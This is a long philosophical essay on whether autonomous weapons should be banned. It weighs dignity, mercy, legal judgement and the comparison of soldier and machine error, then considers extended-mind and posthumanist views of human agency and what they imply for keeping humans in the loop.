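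Philosophers call an objection *consequentialist* if it depends on the results of an act and *deontological* if it would hold whatever the results. The difference has practical importance for campaigners. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn that anyone who rejects these weapons because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers will have to accept them once they can. Rosert and Sauer would therefore make human dignity the main objection.

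One consequentialist objection is that a government that expects few casualties may go to war more readily. This objection becomes stronger as the weapons improve. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds it the most persuasive objection, but adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

### Dignity

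Heyns is mainly concerned with people whom the law allows an enemy to kill, such as soldiers. He argues that they still have a right to dignity, which means that others must treat each of them as a separate and irreplaceable person. Someone must therefore consider whether killing is necessary in the particular case, but people who write a targeting program make that decision in advance and in the abstract.

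Heyns compares a fully autonomous weapon to a mandatory death penalty, which judges must impose on everyone who meets criteria set by a legislature. Many lawyers regard such a law as a violation of the right to life, because nobody considers the particular case. The weapon likewise applies a general rule to whoever fits it. Its victims become objects to destroy, and they have nobody to appeal to. Heyns thinks the weapon also damages the dignity of the people in whose name it kills, because they give up a moral choice they could have been held responsible for.

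The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the law of war. As Heyns describes his argument, the law implicitly requires a person to deliberate before using lethal force. A commander has no authority to kill without deliberating, so she cannot delegate such authority to a machine. Asaro makes the same claim about law in general. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes his statement that justice "cannot be delegated to automated processes".

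The usual reply is that bombs and shells don't recognise their victims either. Heller points to the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s. A helicopter drops it after a sonar contact, and it attacks any submarine within range. During the Cold War the American CAPTOR mine waited in deep water and launched a torpedo at any Soviet submarine it detected. In barrage fire, gunners shell an area without aiming at anyone in particular. Heller also argues that the people who chose the class of targets decided to kill, and that the weapon carries out their decision without deciding anything itself.

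The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic, both members of a campaign group of scholars, answered him in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2025. They argue that a soldier who fires into an area understands what it means to kill someone, even without knowing whom, and that AI-enabled weapons would recognise a much broader range of targets than a torpedo does. Their answer works well for barrage fire but less well for the CAPTOR, because nobody was present when the mine fired. The sailors who laid it knew what killing means, but that doesn't distinguish the mine from a drone, because the officer who launches a drone knows it too.

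Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concludes that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways but are not unique in doing so. She advises critics not to rely on dignity alone. One could consistently accept that mines and barrages are undignified too, but dignity would then be a reason to object to much of modern warfare, and would not show that autonomous weapons are evil in a way other weapons are not.

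Heyns condemns fewer weapons than his language suggests. He requires human deliberation somewhere in the process leading to an attack, though not before every shot. He thinks people may have made the important decisions themselves if an operator sends a weapon to an area without civilians, or a programmer gives it one person's face to look for. By that standard, the CAPTOR might be acceptable. His argument applies most clearly to a weapon that searches for people to kill in circumstances nobody has considered.

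The comparison with the death penalty is also imperfect. As Heyns notes, the law of war lets commanders attack people because they belong to a category, such as enemy soldiers, whether or not they pose an immediate threat. Condemning everyone in a category would be scandalous in a courtroom, but it is legally normal in war. The mandatory death penalty also requires killing, whereas the law of war only permits it, and soldiers may always decide not to fire.

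### Holding back

Many critics believe that only someone who understands what a life is worth may take one. Schwarz and Renic write that machines have no conception of the value of life or of the horror of a violent death. Heller replies that soldiers in a firefight mostly think about surviving. He also cites studies in which drone operators had much lower rates of post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat. He sees no reason why someone who programs or launches a weapon could not feel the gravity of doing so.

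Heyns grants that some people lack this understanding too, but says that machines by their nature can never have it. This difference seems to matter to the person killed only if the soldier's understanding sometimes leads him not to shoot.

Soldiers sometimes spare enemies they could kill. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, but didn't, partly because he was a poor shot and partly because a man in that position was "visibly a fellow-creature". In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came across a badly damaged Allied bomber that he could have shot down, and escorted it to safety.

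Shany and Shereshevsky, two legal scholars, base their case against autonomous weapons on Orwell's story, which they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer. They assume for the sake of argument that machines can obey the law better than people. Normally, an enemy soldier is protected both by the law and by the possibility that nobody will be willing to carry out a lawful attack. If armies programmed weapons to attack wherever the law allowed, only the legal protection would remain, and an army could use all the force the law permits, all the time. Heyns makes the same point about soldiers who decide that an attack is "lawful, but it's awful".

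Shany and Shereshevsky say that choice itself matters, even if a soldier holds back on a whim. They argue that it lets people hope their fate is still open, and that soldiers who can refuse to fire keep some of their humanity. This argument overvalues the mere possibility of being spared. Engineers could program a drone to spare one target in fifty at random, and its targets could then hope to be spared, but nobody would call the drone humane. The enemy soldier Orwell spared was fortunate because he faced someone who could see a reason to spare him and act on it.

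Engineers might try to program some of these reasons too, for instance by having a weapon ignore soldiers who are bathing. A commander can also show mercy in advance by forbidding attacks on retreating troops. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a weapon designed for restraint would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that governments plan to build one. They also note that its restraint would still follow a script. That script could cover only the cases its programmers anticipated, which would probably not include the example of the trousers.

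Heller answers that compassion has nothing to do with whether an attack is legal, that anger and stress do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and that mercy can have bad results. The man Orwell spared was presumably carrying a message to an officer, and the message might have led to the deaths of some of Orwell's comrades. Basing the argument on choice does not avoid this problem, because a soldier who is able to spare a lawful target is also able to shoot a prisoner.

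Nobody has the numbers needed to compare the two effects. Suppose that soldiers encounter 1,000 people whom they may lawfully kill. They spare 20 and kill 40 civilians by mistake, so 1,020 people die. Machines would spare nobody but kill only 15 civilians, so 1,015 people would die. If the soldiers had spared 30 instead, 1,010 people would have died, fewer than with the machines. But the machines would still have killed 25 fewer civilians, so someone who thinks that civilians have a stronger claim to protection than soldiers might still prefer the machines.

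### Can a program apply the law?

The international lawyer Ioannis Kalpouzos argues that legal judgement in war is more than calculation and that no algorithm can replace it. Proportionality is the most obvious example. Heyns points out that lawyers explain this rule with ideas such as common sense, good faith and what a reasonable commander would do. The value of a target also changes as the battle develops. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, endorses Taylor Woodcock's related objection that it is a mistake to equate an algorithm's output with human judgement.

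This objection may be a prediction that no program will match a careful commander's decisions, in which case a good enough program would refute it. Or it may mean that even the right output is not a legal judgement, because the law requires a person to do the weighing. Heyns takes the second view of courts. He believes people would not accept that a computer can dispense justice, even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a judge's.

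Armed forces already use numbers to decide how many civilian deaths to accept, for example when an order sets a maximum per strike. The standard reply is therefore that a machine would only do more consistently what officers do now. But an officer can keep to a maximum without judging whether the deaths are proportionate to the military advantage. A better reply is that the proportionality rule concerns *expected* harm, which a commander might weigh before launch.

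Heller adds that much of the law requires no weighing, because its categories mostly depend on visible conduct. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. A soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller argues that this "machine logic" is what lets soldiers comply with the law, since people are very bad at reading one another's minds. He acknowledges exceptions where human judgement is necessary, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

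His examples concern distinction and do little to show that a program could judge proportionality. Even visible conduct can be difficult for software to classify. Schwarz and Renic cite research showing that computers have difficulty recognising violent behaviour because people perform the same action in many different ways and different actions can look alike. For example, a rule that treats raised hands as surrender could miss a wounded man who can raise only one.

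### Ideal soldiers and ideal machines

Heller mainly objects that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls his fear and anger, and does exactly what he intends. Over decades of research, psychologists have found that real people do none of these things reliably, especially in danger.

Trabucco and Heller had already collected some of the evidence in *Beyond the Ban*. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles that American forces lost. In one experiment, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding one too. Trabucco and Heller also state that misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. That figure probably covers only casualties caused by foreign or government forces, since insurgents killed many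 civilians deliberately.

They propose to compare soldiers and machines task by task. For example, an attacker who sees a civilian truck loaded with building supplies has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is not carrying ammunition. Researchers would measure how well soldiers and machines perform each task, estimate how much both could improve, and identify the situations where machines would do better.

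Heller argues from this comparison that a military may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon complies with the law there at least as well as human soldiers, and that the state must prove it does. The same weapon could meet this standard at sea but not in a city. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, had similarly urged the Geneva diplomats to focus more on preventing mistaken attacks and less on human control as a process.

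Not every critic of autonomous weapons idealises soldiers. Heyns called human compliance with the law "appallingly low" and said machines should be compared with real people in the same situation. But he wanted to hold machines to a higher standard than the average soldier, partly because those who judge soldiers are often sympathetic comrades.

Schwarz and Renic concede that soldiers are cognitively and morally flawed, but argue that Heller compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine. They traced his figure of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects to a vendor's own material, and his figure of "nearly 95%" for detecting weapons to a promotional video for a product meant to find concealed guns in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is much evidence of how accurate a machine would be on a battlefield where the enemy is hiding.

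They also doubt that removing emotion makes war more humane. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) pointed out that systematic killing was a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. A machine that feels no hatred can still carry out the plans of people who do, so there is reason not to treat the absence of anger as a safeguard by itself. This does not show that machines would make more mistakes than soldiers under the same orders.

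Bo accepts that human decision-making has limits and that soldiers already escape criminal responsibility for many mistakes. But she objects that the comparison has no baseline, because armed forces keep much of the relevant information secret and statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. She also argues that human and machine errors are mixed together. For example, a targeting system may treat frequent changes of phone number, combined with other signs, as evidence that someone is a fighter. A person made that assumption, software applies it to thousands of people, and an officer approves the result, so it makes little sense to ask whether the human or the machine made the mistake. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes a similar point about single weapons, whose reliability depends on who uses them and where.

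In his reply, Heller concedes that companies exaggerate and that governments must not leave legal reviews to them. He says machines may take decades to match soldiers in close urban fighting, and may never do so. He also agrees that researchers should study people and machines working together, and that Israel's use of Lavender is a cause for concern. But he insists that machines are easier to prepare for combat, because an army can put a machine through far more training situations than a person, and can't realistically train anyone to cope with the fear of death.

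The last point is persuasive about fear, but machines have their own weaknesses, such as being fooled by decoys that would not fool a child. The missing statistics Bo complains about are also a more serious problem for Heller than he admits. A state cannot prove that its weapon performs at least as well as soldiers if nobody has reliable figures for soldiers. If Heller's test is applied strictly and requires that proof, it would for now forbid many of the weapons he hopes to see.

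In Opinio Juris' *Revised Version of My Killer Robots Article* (2023), Heller acknowledges another gap in his argument. If autonomous weapons only carry out the intentions of their programmers and operators, those people's flaws should affect the weapons. He responds that programmers and operators work earlier and away from the fighting, so they are much more likely to decide rationally. That should help with fear and exhaustion, but it does less to prevent false assumptions. The officers who set the coordinates for the school in Minab were not under fire either.

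### A platoon leader's mistake

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Ramos (2026) recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People* that intercepted radio messages indicated the enemy was following his patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

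The incident may be weaker evidence for Heller than it seems. Tired soldiers who expected an enemy saw one, and each report made the next more believable. But a machine relying on the same reports might have reached the same conclusion, because they all indicated an enemy. Only different information, such as the positions of the other American troops, was likely to reveal the mistake.

Ramos concludes that AI should inform such decisions but not make them. He thinks a system that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. But in close ground combat, a child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he believes software can compute probabilities but cannot judge which it is. His own mistake shows that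 human judgement can also fail badly. He offers no evidence that people judge such scenes better than future machines would, so his claim that software will never be able to judge them is a prediction.

He and Heller both think that autonomous weapons are most promising at sea and in the air and least promising in a crowded street. Ramos adds that comparing soldiers with machines leaves out another option, a soldier with better information. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls an American strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, and another that killed ten misidentified civilians there in 2021. If better procedures could have prevented such mistakes, a weapon should have to outperform soldiers who follow those procedures, not just soldiers as they are now.

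### Who would change their mind?

We can tell a dispute about facts from a dispute about values by imagining that the facts are known. Suppose ten years of reliable records showed that, in attacks on infantry in open country, autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as human soldiers did, with no increase in the number of wars or attacks.

Heller would approve of the weapons there. If the records showed the opposite, he says, he would join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ramos would have to give up at least part of his claim about ground combat, and Bo would have the baseline she lacks. These disagreements are largely factual, though the evidence may take decades to collect.

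Heyns's position would not change, since he writes that full autonomy should remain forbidden even if it can save many lives. Schwarz and Renic defend the view that machines are unfit to kill however accurate they are, but they also argue at length that the technology does not work well enough. Heller fairly complains that he cannot tell whether they reject comparing machines with humans or only expect machines to perform worse.

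Heller's own position also depends on a value judgment that records of civilian deaths cannot settle. He measures success mainly by compliance with the law, and the law allows an attacker to kill conscripts in their sleep. By that measure, a weapon that killed every sleeping conscript and no civilians would do better than an army that spared some of the conscripts but made a few more mistakes.

Shany and Shereshevsky hold that the loss of human choice counts heavily against autonomous weapons, but that a dramatic reduction in harm could outweigh it. They do not say how large the reduction would have to be. Their position is more plausible than either an absolute ban on principle or giving the loss no weight. A ban is difficult to defend to the civilians who would die because of it, since most of them would presumably care more about surviving than about who or what aimed the weapon. But it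 would be strange to ignore the lives that soldiers spare.

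## In what sense have humans always been more than human?

Some anthropologists and philosophers hold a more-than-human view, on which human abilities, including judgement, have always developed together with tools and surroundings. On this view, a person without any technology would be an incomplete human being. These scholars doubt that it was ever possible to separate what a person decides from what the person's tools contribute. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that armies will lose choices that seem to be entirely a soldier's own, such as sparing an enemy, and this fear makes sense only if such a separation is possible.

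This view differs from transhumanism, which *Hybridity and Humility* (Schwarz, 2017) describes as an ethical position in favour of enhancing people through technology. Someone can believe that tools made us what we are without supporting such enhancement.

The weak form of the more-than-human view is that tools influence what people can do, notice and want, which hardly anyone denies. The strong form is that tools are part of human agency, as muscle is part of a heart, and don't just influence it, as exercise influences a heart. Four groups of writers have defended versions of the strong form, but they disagree about what the tools are part of.

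### Did people invent tools, or tools people?

In *Gesture and Speech*, first published in French in the 1960s, the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan (1993) argues that tools came before large brains. Scholars had once imagined that a large-brained ape became clever enough to invent tools. Leroi-Gourhan relied on the 1959 discovery in East Africa of a creature its finders called Zinjanthropus. It had a very small brain, but it walked upright and its remains lay among stone tools.

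Leroi-Gourhan names four criteria of humanity: upright posture, a short face, hands that are free during walking, and the possession of movable tools. He does not include a large brain. He thinks upright posture came first and freed the hands for tools. The hands then took over work that other animals do with their jaws, which left the face free for speech, and the brain grew as a result.

Since then, in Leroi-Gourhan's account, people have moved one ability after another out of their bodies. At first the hand moved the tool directly. Later it drove simple machines, and once animals or mills supplied the force, it only had to start the machines. With automatic machines, he writes, the hand merely sets off "a programmed process", so part of the memory of how to do the work has also left the body.

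The philosopher Bernard Stiegler concludes more radically, in *Technics and Time 1*, that the tool invented the human as much as the human invented the tool. He reasons that stone tools and brains changed together over hundreds of thousands of years, so slowly that it is hard to picture a human inventor directing the process. In his view, people did not first have an inner life and then express it in objects. A tool is therefore "not a mere extension of the human body" but part of what makes the body human.

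His argument depends on a distinction between three kinds of memory. Genes store what a species has inherited. A nervous system stores what one animal has learned, which disappears when the animal dies. The third kind is stored in objects. A chipped flint can outlast its maker, and somebody else can learn from it where to strike. Stiegler calls this build-up of experience outside the body *epiphylogenesis*. Every child is born into a past it never lived through but can adopt through tools, buildings and writing.

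Later research supports part of this. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews evidence that tools and bodies shaped each other. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, and *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (2025) found no sign that toolmaking was lost between then and 1.5 million years ago. People today with longer fingers and a stronger grip use stone flakes more efficiently, so such hands could have helped early toolmakers survive. Training in stone toolmaking also changes connections in modern volunteers' brains.

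It can be hard to tell whether a tool or the anatomy suited to it came first. In modern humans, a bone in the middle of the hand has a small projection that steadies the joint under heavy loads. The earliest known example is 1.42 million years old, whereas large hand-axes appeared about 1.75 million years ago. The projection may have evolved because people used hand-axes, or it may be older than the known fossils and have made hand-axes possible. Key calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. He also warns that several of the feedback loops he describes, including those that link tools to walking and throwing, are still conjecture.

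Other findings fit Stiegler's strong claim less well. Footprints show that human relatives walked upright 3.66 million years ago, before the oldest known tools, though Key thinks toolmaking may be older than the surviving record. Several species probably made stone tools. Most researchers now place Zinjanthropus on a side branch that died out, so toolmaking alone did not produce people like us. According to *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* (2023), orangutans can make tools like the earliest ones without being taught, and those tools probably don't mark a mental advance. But Stiegler thinks even the first blow struck with a stone involved anticipating the future.

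Johnson (2022), in *The Prehistory of Technology*, makes the related criticism that Stiegler compresses some two million years of gradual change when he writes that the essentials of humanity arrived "in a single stroke". Leroi-Gourhan could say that Zinjanthropus was already human in some ways and not yet in others, whereas Stiegler tends to ask whether it was human or not.

The statement that there was no human before technology is also partly true by definition, since Leroi-Gourhan makes tools a criterion of humanity. Moreover, something that shaped humans in the distant past need not be part of them now. Cutting and cooking food probably allowed our ancestors' teeth to become smaller, but cooking is not part of a person's teeth, and someone who eats only raw food for a day is still fully human. Evolutionary history can show that tools shaped the capacity to judge, but not that a particular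 tool is part of someone's judgement today.

### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers make that claim about living individuals in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Mentally turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about a third of that, including the time to choose the button. Skilled players therefore often turn a shape to see whether it fits, as well as to position it. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to judge the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

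Their best-known example concerns two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

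They don't think that every useful object is part of a mind. The notebook has four features that support their conclusion:

- **Constant use.** Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it might be relevant.
- **Easy access.** He can find the information without difficulty.
- **Trust.** He accepts what he reads automatically.
- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information earlier, which is why it is there.

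A guidebook that Otto consulted once would not qualify, and the internet would usually fail several of the criteria. Clark and Chalmers allow for unclear cases, and they are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs without noticing. They also do not claim that everything mental can extend outside the head, and conscious experience may depend on the brain alone.

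One difference is that Otto could lose his notebook. But Inga could lose access to her memory by drinking too much, and we don't say her beliefs vanish whenever she falls asleep. Another difference is that Otto has to look at a page. Clark and Chalmers reply that this is a difference in how retrieving the information feels, and that a person whose memories appeared as text before their eyes would still have memories.

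The notebook can also be wrong. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who has written down 51st Street by mistake. The two men's brains are identical, but the twin walks to the wrong street, and Clark and Chalmers say he has a different belief. His trust in the notebook helps make the entry his belief even though it is false, so a device can be part of someone's mind and still mislead them.

In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark extended the argument from an unusual patient to everyone. A cyborg combines organism and machine, and Clark thinks people have been cyborgs for as long as they have had language and writing, because human brains readily adapt to whatever aids are reliably around. He points out that someone wearing a watch will say "yes" when asked whether they know the time, before looking at it. We treat the time as something they already know. But this is a fact about how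 people talk, and they may only mean that they can find out.

### A person with a gun

The French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour is more interested in who acts than in where a mind ends. In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) starts from two slogans in the American gun control debate. Supporters of control say guns kill people, which suggests that a gun can turn a peaceful citizen into a killer. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people, as though the gun merely carried out an intention its owner already had.

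Latour thinks both slogans wrongly assume that the person and the object are already fixed before they meet. Suppose an angry person who wants to hurt an enemy picks up a gun. The gun might be a simple tool that lets them do what they already intended, only faster. Or the gun's function might completely determine what they do. Latour thinks it is more common for a new goal to appear. The person only wanted to injure the enemy but, with a gun in hand, now wants to kill. The one who acts is then a "citizen-gun" or "gun-citizen". The gun changes too, from a sporting gun into a weapon.

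He calls anything, human or not, that contributes to an action in this way an *actant*, and regards action as a property of the whole combination. He writes that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies." An aircraft needs runways, mechanics, fuel and orders to fly, and a gunner needs a gun to be a soldier, though he remains human without one.

Latour's speed bump may be a better example, because it works when nobody is present. A university wants drivers to slow down so that they don't hit students. Signs that appeal to drivers' conscience often fail. A concrete bump makes them slow down to protect their suspension. Their reason has changed from concern for others to self-interest, but the university still gets the result it wanted. The engineers' decision affects every car even after they have left. Latour argues that materials change what people can achieve and how, so the engineers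 did not simply impose their will on passive concrete. For instance, a bump also slows ambulances, which a police officer would wave through.

These examples support different claims. The gun changes what its owner wants, but alcohol can do the same to a driver, and few people would treat the two as a combined actor or say they share the blame. Flying is stronger evidence for a combined actor, since no single person could carry hundreds of passengers across an ocean. But the flight's dependence on the runway and the engines doesn't mean they take part in the decision to fly.

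### The self-contained individual

Donna Haraway and N. Katherine Hayles question the idea of personhood that makes such combinations seem surprising. Haraway, who trained as a biologist, argued in "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) that science had already blurred the boundaries between humans and animals, organisms and machines, and the physical and the non-physical. She used the cyborg as an image of people who have no pure nature to return to. She knew the image came partly from military research, and cited American military command and communication systems. But she did not think its origin determined how people could use it.

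Hayles, a literary scholar, traced the opposing idea in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She drew on the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who found in seventeenth-century English philosophy a conception of the individual as someone who owns his own person and abilities and owes society nothing for them. Macpherson argued that market society had produced this individual, though philosophers presented him as existing before markets. Hayles added that the conception had at best suited people with the wealth, power and leisure to see themselves that way. She used "posthuman" to mean the end of that conception, not the end of humanity.

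The historical argument undermines the assumption that people are self-contained individuals by nature, though it doesn't prove the idea false, since the germ theory of disease has a history too. Responsibility may not depend on that assumption anyway. A surgeon owes her skill to teachers, textbooks and instruments, but she can still decide for good or bad reasons whether to operate.

In her later work, Hayles instead sees *cognitive assemblages*, arrangements in which people and technical systems interpret information and pass the results to one another. *Cognitive Assemblages* (Hayles, 2016) defines cognition broadly as using information to make choices within a context. This covers much more than conscious thought, and in Hayles's *Unthought* (2017) it extends to plants, single-celled organisms and many technical systems.

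One of Hayles's examples of an assemblage is city traffic control. Sensors count cars, a computer adjusts the lights, drivers react to the lights, and engineers watch for trouble and change the program. Nobody in the system makes all the choices that determine how traffic flows. Hayles insists that an assemblage's sensors, moving parts and members' abilities give it a precise structure, so it is not an "amorphous blob".

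Hayles also uses the example of a military drone. A pilot steers it while its own systems keep it level, and Electronic Book Review's *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities* explains that the assemblage can include commanders, lawyers and presidential staff. She regards a drone that flies missions by itself as a more extreme version of the same arrangement.

### Influencing thought and being part of it

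The evidence for each view supports a weak claim more firmly than the strong one its authors want to establish.

| Authors | What the evidence or examples support | What the strong claim adds |
|---|---|---|
| Leroi-Gourhan and Stiegler | Toolmaking helped to shape human hands and probably brains | No human inner life existed before tools |
| Clark and Chalmers | Otto relies on his notebook much as Inga relies on her memory | The entry is itself one of Otto's beliefs |
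| Latour | Objects change what people do and sometimes what they want | The person and the object together are the actor |
| Hayles | People and machines share the work of interpreting information | Cognition belongs to the whole assemblage |

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that showing a close connection is not enough to get from the weak claim to the strong one. In their chapter in Menary's *The Extended Mind* (2010), they accuse Clark of confusing what causes thought with what makes it up. They joke that, by his reasoning, a pencil must think that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark and Chalmers had pointed out that people perform worse when they lose an external aid, just as they would if they lost part of the brain. But people also stop thinking without oxygen, and nobody concludes that the air in the room is part of their thoughts.

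Clark replies that a single neuron doesn't think either, so a pencil can belong to a thinking system without having thoughts of its own. This answers the joke but doesn't explain how to tell a part of the system from something the system merely depends on. Clark and Chalmers answer that a part plays the right role. Oxygen keeps all of Otto's thinking going, whereas the entry "53rd Street" explains why he walked to that particular street.

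Adams and Aizawa therefore offer two differences between the notebook and real memory. The first is that ink marks mean something only because people have agreed on what letters stand for, while thoughts have meaning without such agreement. The second is that human memory has characteristic patterns that a notebook lacks, such as better recall for the beginning and end of a list than for the middle. Clark thinks the comparison with human memory demands too much, since we would not deny that visitors from another planet had memories if they remembered every item equally well.

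Both sides have a point, because they use the word "belief" for different purposes. Otto's notebook is the best way to predict where he will go, but a psychologist studying how memories fade would learn nothing from it. Clark and Chalmers admit that they are recommending a wider use of the word, not reporting the usual one.

Clark and Chalmers's strong claim still leaves a person at the centre, which matters more for the question of human agency. If they are right, the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he wrote in it, consults it and trusts it. Otto then extends beyond his body, but he is still the one who acts. This is less clear if something can count as his belief without his having endorsed it in the past. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe a false entry that somebody else had slipped into the notebook. If he would, other people could change what he believes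 by writing in it.

### If everything acts

Latour's view has no such centre, so it faces a different objection. If every object that makes a difference counts as an actor, the word applies equally to a murderer and a bullet. Latour (2002) reports that colleagues criticised him for confusing the moral reason that people owe one another with how technical objects function.

Latour had already denied wanting "to extend subjectivity to things" or to treat people like objects. He wanted to describe how people and things combine without first sorting them into subjects and objects. The editors who introduce his *Where Are the Missing Masses?* likewise explain that machines can play a role comparable to people's without thinking or deciding as people do.

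This is a good defence of Latour's method. An investigator who wants to know why drivers slow down should look at the bump as well as the drivers. But when Latour writes that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants", "responsibility" can mean either causing something or having to answer for it. Objects can share only the first kind. Ice can cause a car to slide, but it is the driver who has to explain why she drove so fast. Latour's emphasis on the whole airline is useful when investigators find that no individual's decision explains a plane crash, but they still have to question people about what happened.

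Hayles avoids part of the problem because she distinguishes things that interpret information from material forces. An avalanche can bury a village, but it has no alternatives to choose between. On her account, a gun would also be a material force, while a drone that steers itself would interpret information, as plants and people do. She also separates cognition from *thinking*, by which she means conscious abilities such as reasoning, forming abstract ideas and using language.

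Her distinction therefore doesn't separate people from things, and it isn't meant to. But agency, in the sense of acting for reasons one understands, requires more than cognition as she defines it. A traffic computer can lengthen a green light because its sensors count more cars, without understanding why people want to get home, so it can share cognition with people without sharing their agency. Cognition was easier to separate from thinking in 2017, before language models could generate reasons in fluent prose, though generating a reason doesn't prove that a model understands it or acted on it.

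Hayles could answer that conscious reasons are less independent than they seem, because they rest on a lot of unconscious processing. That is true, and it counts against the idea that a person surveys all the facts and then freely decides, but it doesn't make the person's role the same as the machine's. A driver who brakes near a school before she has consciously seen a child can later understand why braking was right, and can drive more slowly there the next day.

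Haraway thought people remained responsible even when the boundary between human and machine blurred. In her manifesto, she argues for "pleasure in the confusion of boundaries and for responsibility in their construction". If nature doesn't settle where a person ends and a machine begins, people have to draw the line themselves, and others can ask them to justify where they drew it.

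## If humans were always joined to their tools, is anything lost when they leave the loop?

If the more-than-human view is right, a soldier with a rifle was never a purely human decision-maker. The scholars who apply this view to war mostly reject the inference that an autonomous weapon is just the newest tool, and that an army loses nothing distinctively human when it takes people out of targeting. Several of them use the view to argue for stricter limits on autonomous weapons.

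### Decisions that people and machines already share

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has long studied how people work with machines, and Jutta Weber, a scholar of science and technology, wrote *Human–machine autonomies* (2016) to strengthen the case against automating weapons. They argue that autonomy depends on how people and equipment are arranged, and isn't something a person or a device has alone. A drone operator may be able to decide on an attack with live video and time to watch it, but not with only a score and a few seconds.

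Suchman returns to this argument in her chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). She asks how far any such arrangement lets people be responsible and accountable. She does not treat people and machines as interchangeable, because in her view human autonomy means directing oneself in circumstances that no rule fully describes, whereas designers have to specify when a machine should act. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians essentially as people who are not combatants, and Suchman told the Geneva delegates in 2016 that no recognition program could be based on that definition. Language models have since made her argument harder to defend, because nobody writes down every condition under which such a model acts. She answers that learning systems still depend on the data available to them.

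The political geographer Louise Amoore doubts that the "human in the loop" is a separate person. In UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Cloud Ethics*, a conversation about her 2020 book of that name, she describes interviewing surgeons who operate with robots. When they said "we", they meant the team and the robot, whose wrist turns further than a human one. She also points out that an algorithm contains many earlier human decisions. Police software that estimates whether someone can safely be released may draw on hundreds of thousands of past cases, so an officer who follows it is partly following decisions other officers made about other people. The same would be true of an officer who approves a name on a list of suspected fighters, if the software learned to identify fighters from names earlier analysts had chosen.

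The legal scholar Emily Jones applies posthuman feminism, which questions ranking humans above everything else and men above other humans, to autonomous weapons. According to Fleur Johns's review for Völkerrechtsblog, Jones argues that diplomats imagine humans and machines as separate and so overlook the life-and-death decisions they already make together. Her examples include soldiers who take performance-enhancing drugs or wear devices that locate gunfire, and Patriot missile crews whose control is only nominal. Governments such as Britain's can then promise not to cross a line that supposedly nobody has crossed, while they continue to develop systems that combine people and machines.

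### Is nothing lost?

None of these writers claims that people lose nothing when they leave the loop, though the political theorist Nandita Biswas Mellamphy comes closest. In *Humans “in the Loop”?* she considers three scenarios: humans command, humans and machines share control, or nobody oversees the machines. A related essay, EuropeNow's *Re-thinking “Human-centric” AI*, distinguishes critical from speculative posthumanism. Critical posthumanists hold that humans develop together with animals and machines, but they still expect some human oversight. Speculative posthumanists imagine a world that humans don't govern, in which human values may have no place.

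Biswas Mellamphy objects to treating human control as the ideal because philosophers long used the same ideal to justify rule over women, slaves and colonial subjects, whom they considered less rational. Amoore has a similar worry, and recalls Donna Haraway's complaint that people who talk of human agency have usually meant a tiny fraction of humanity.

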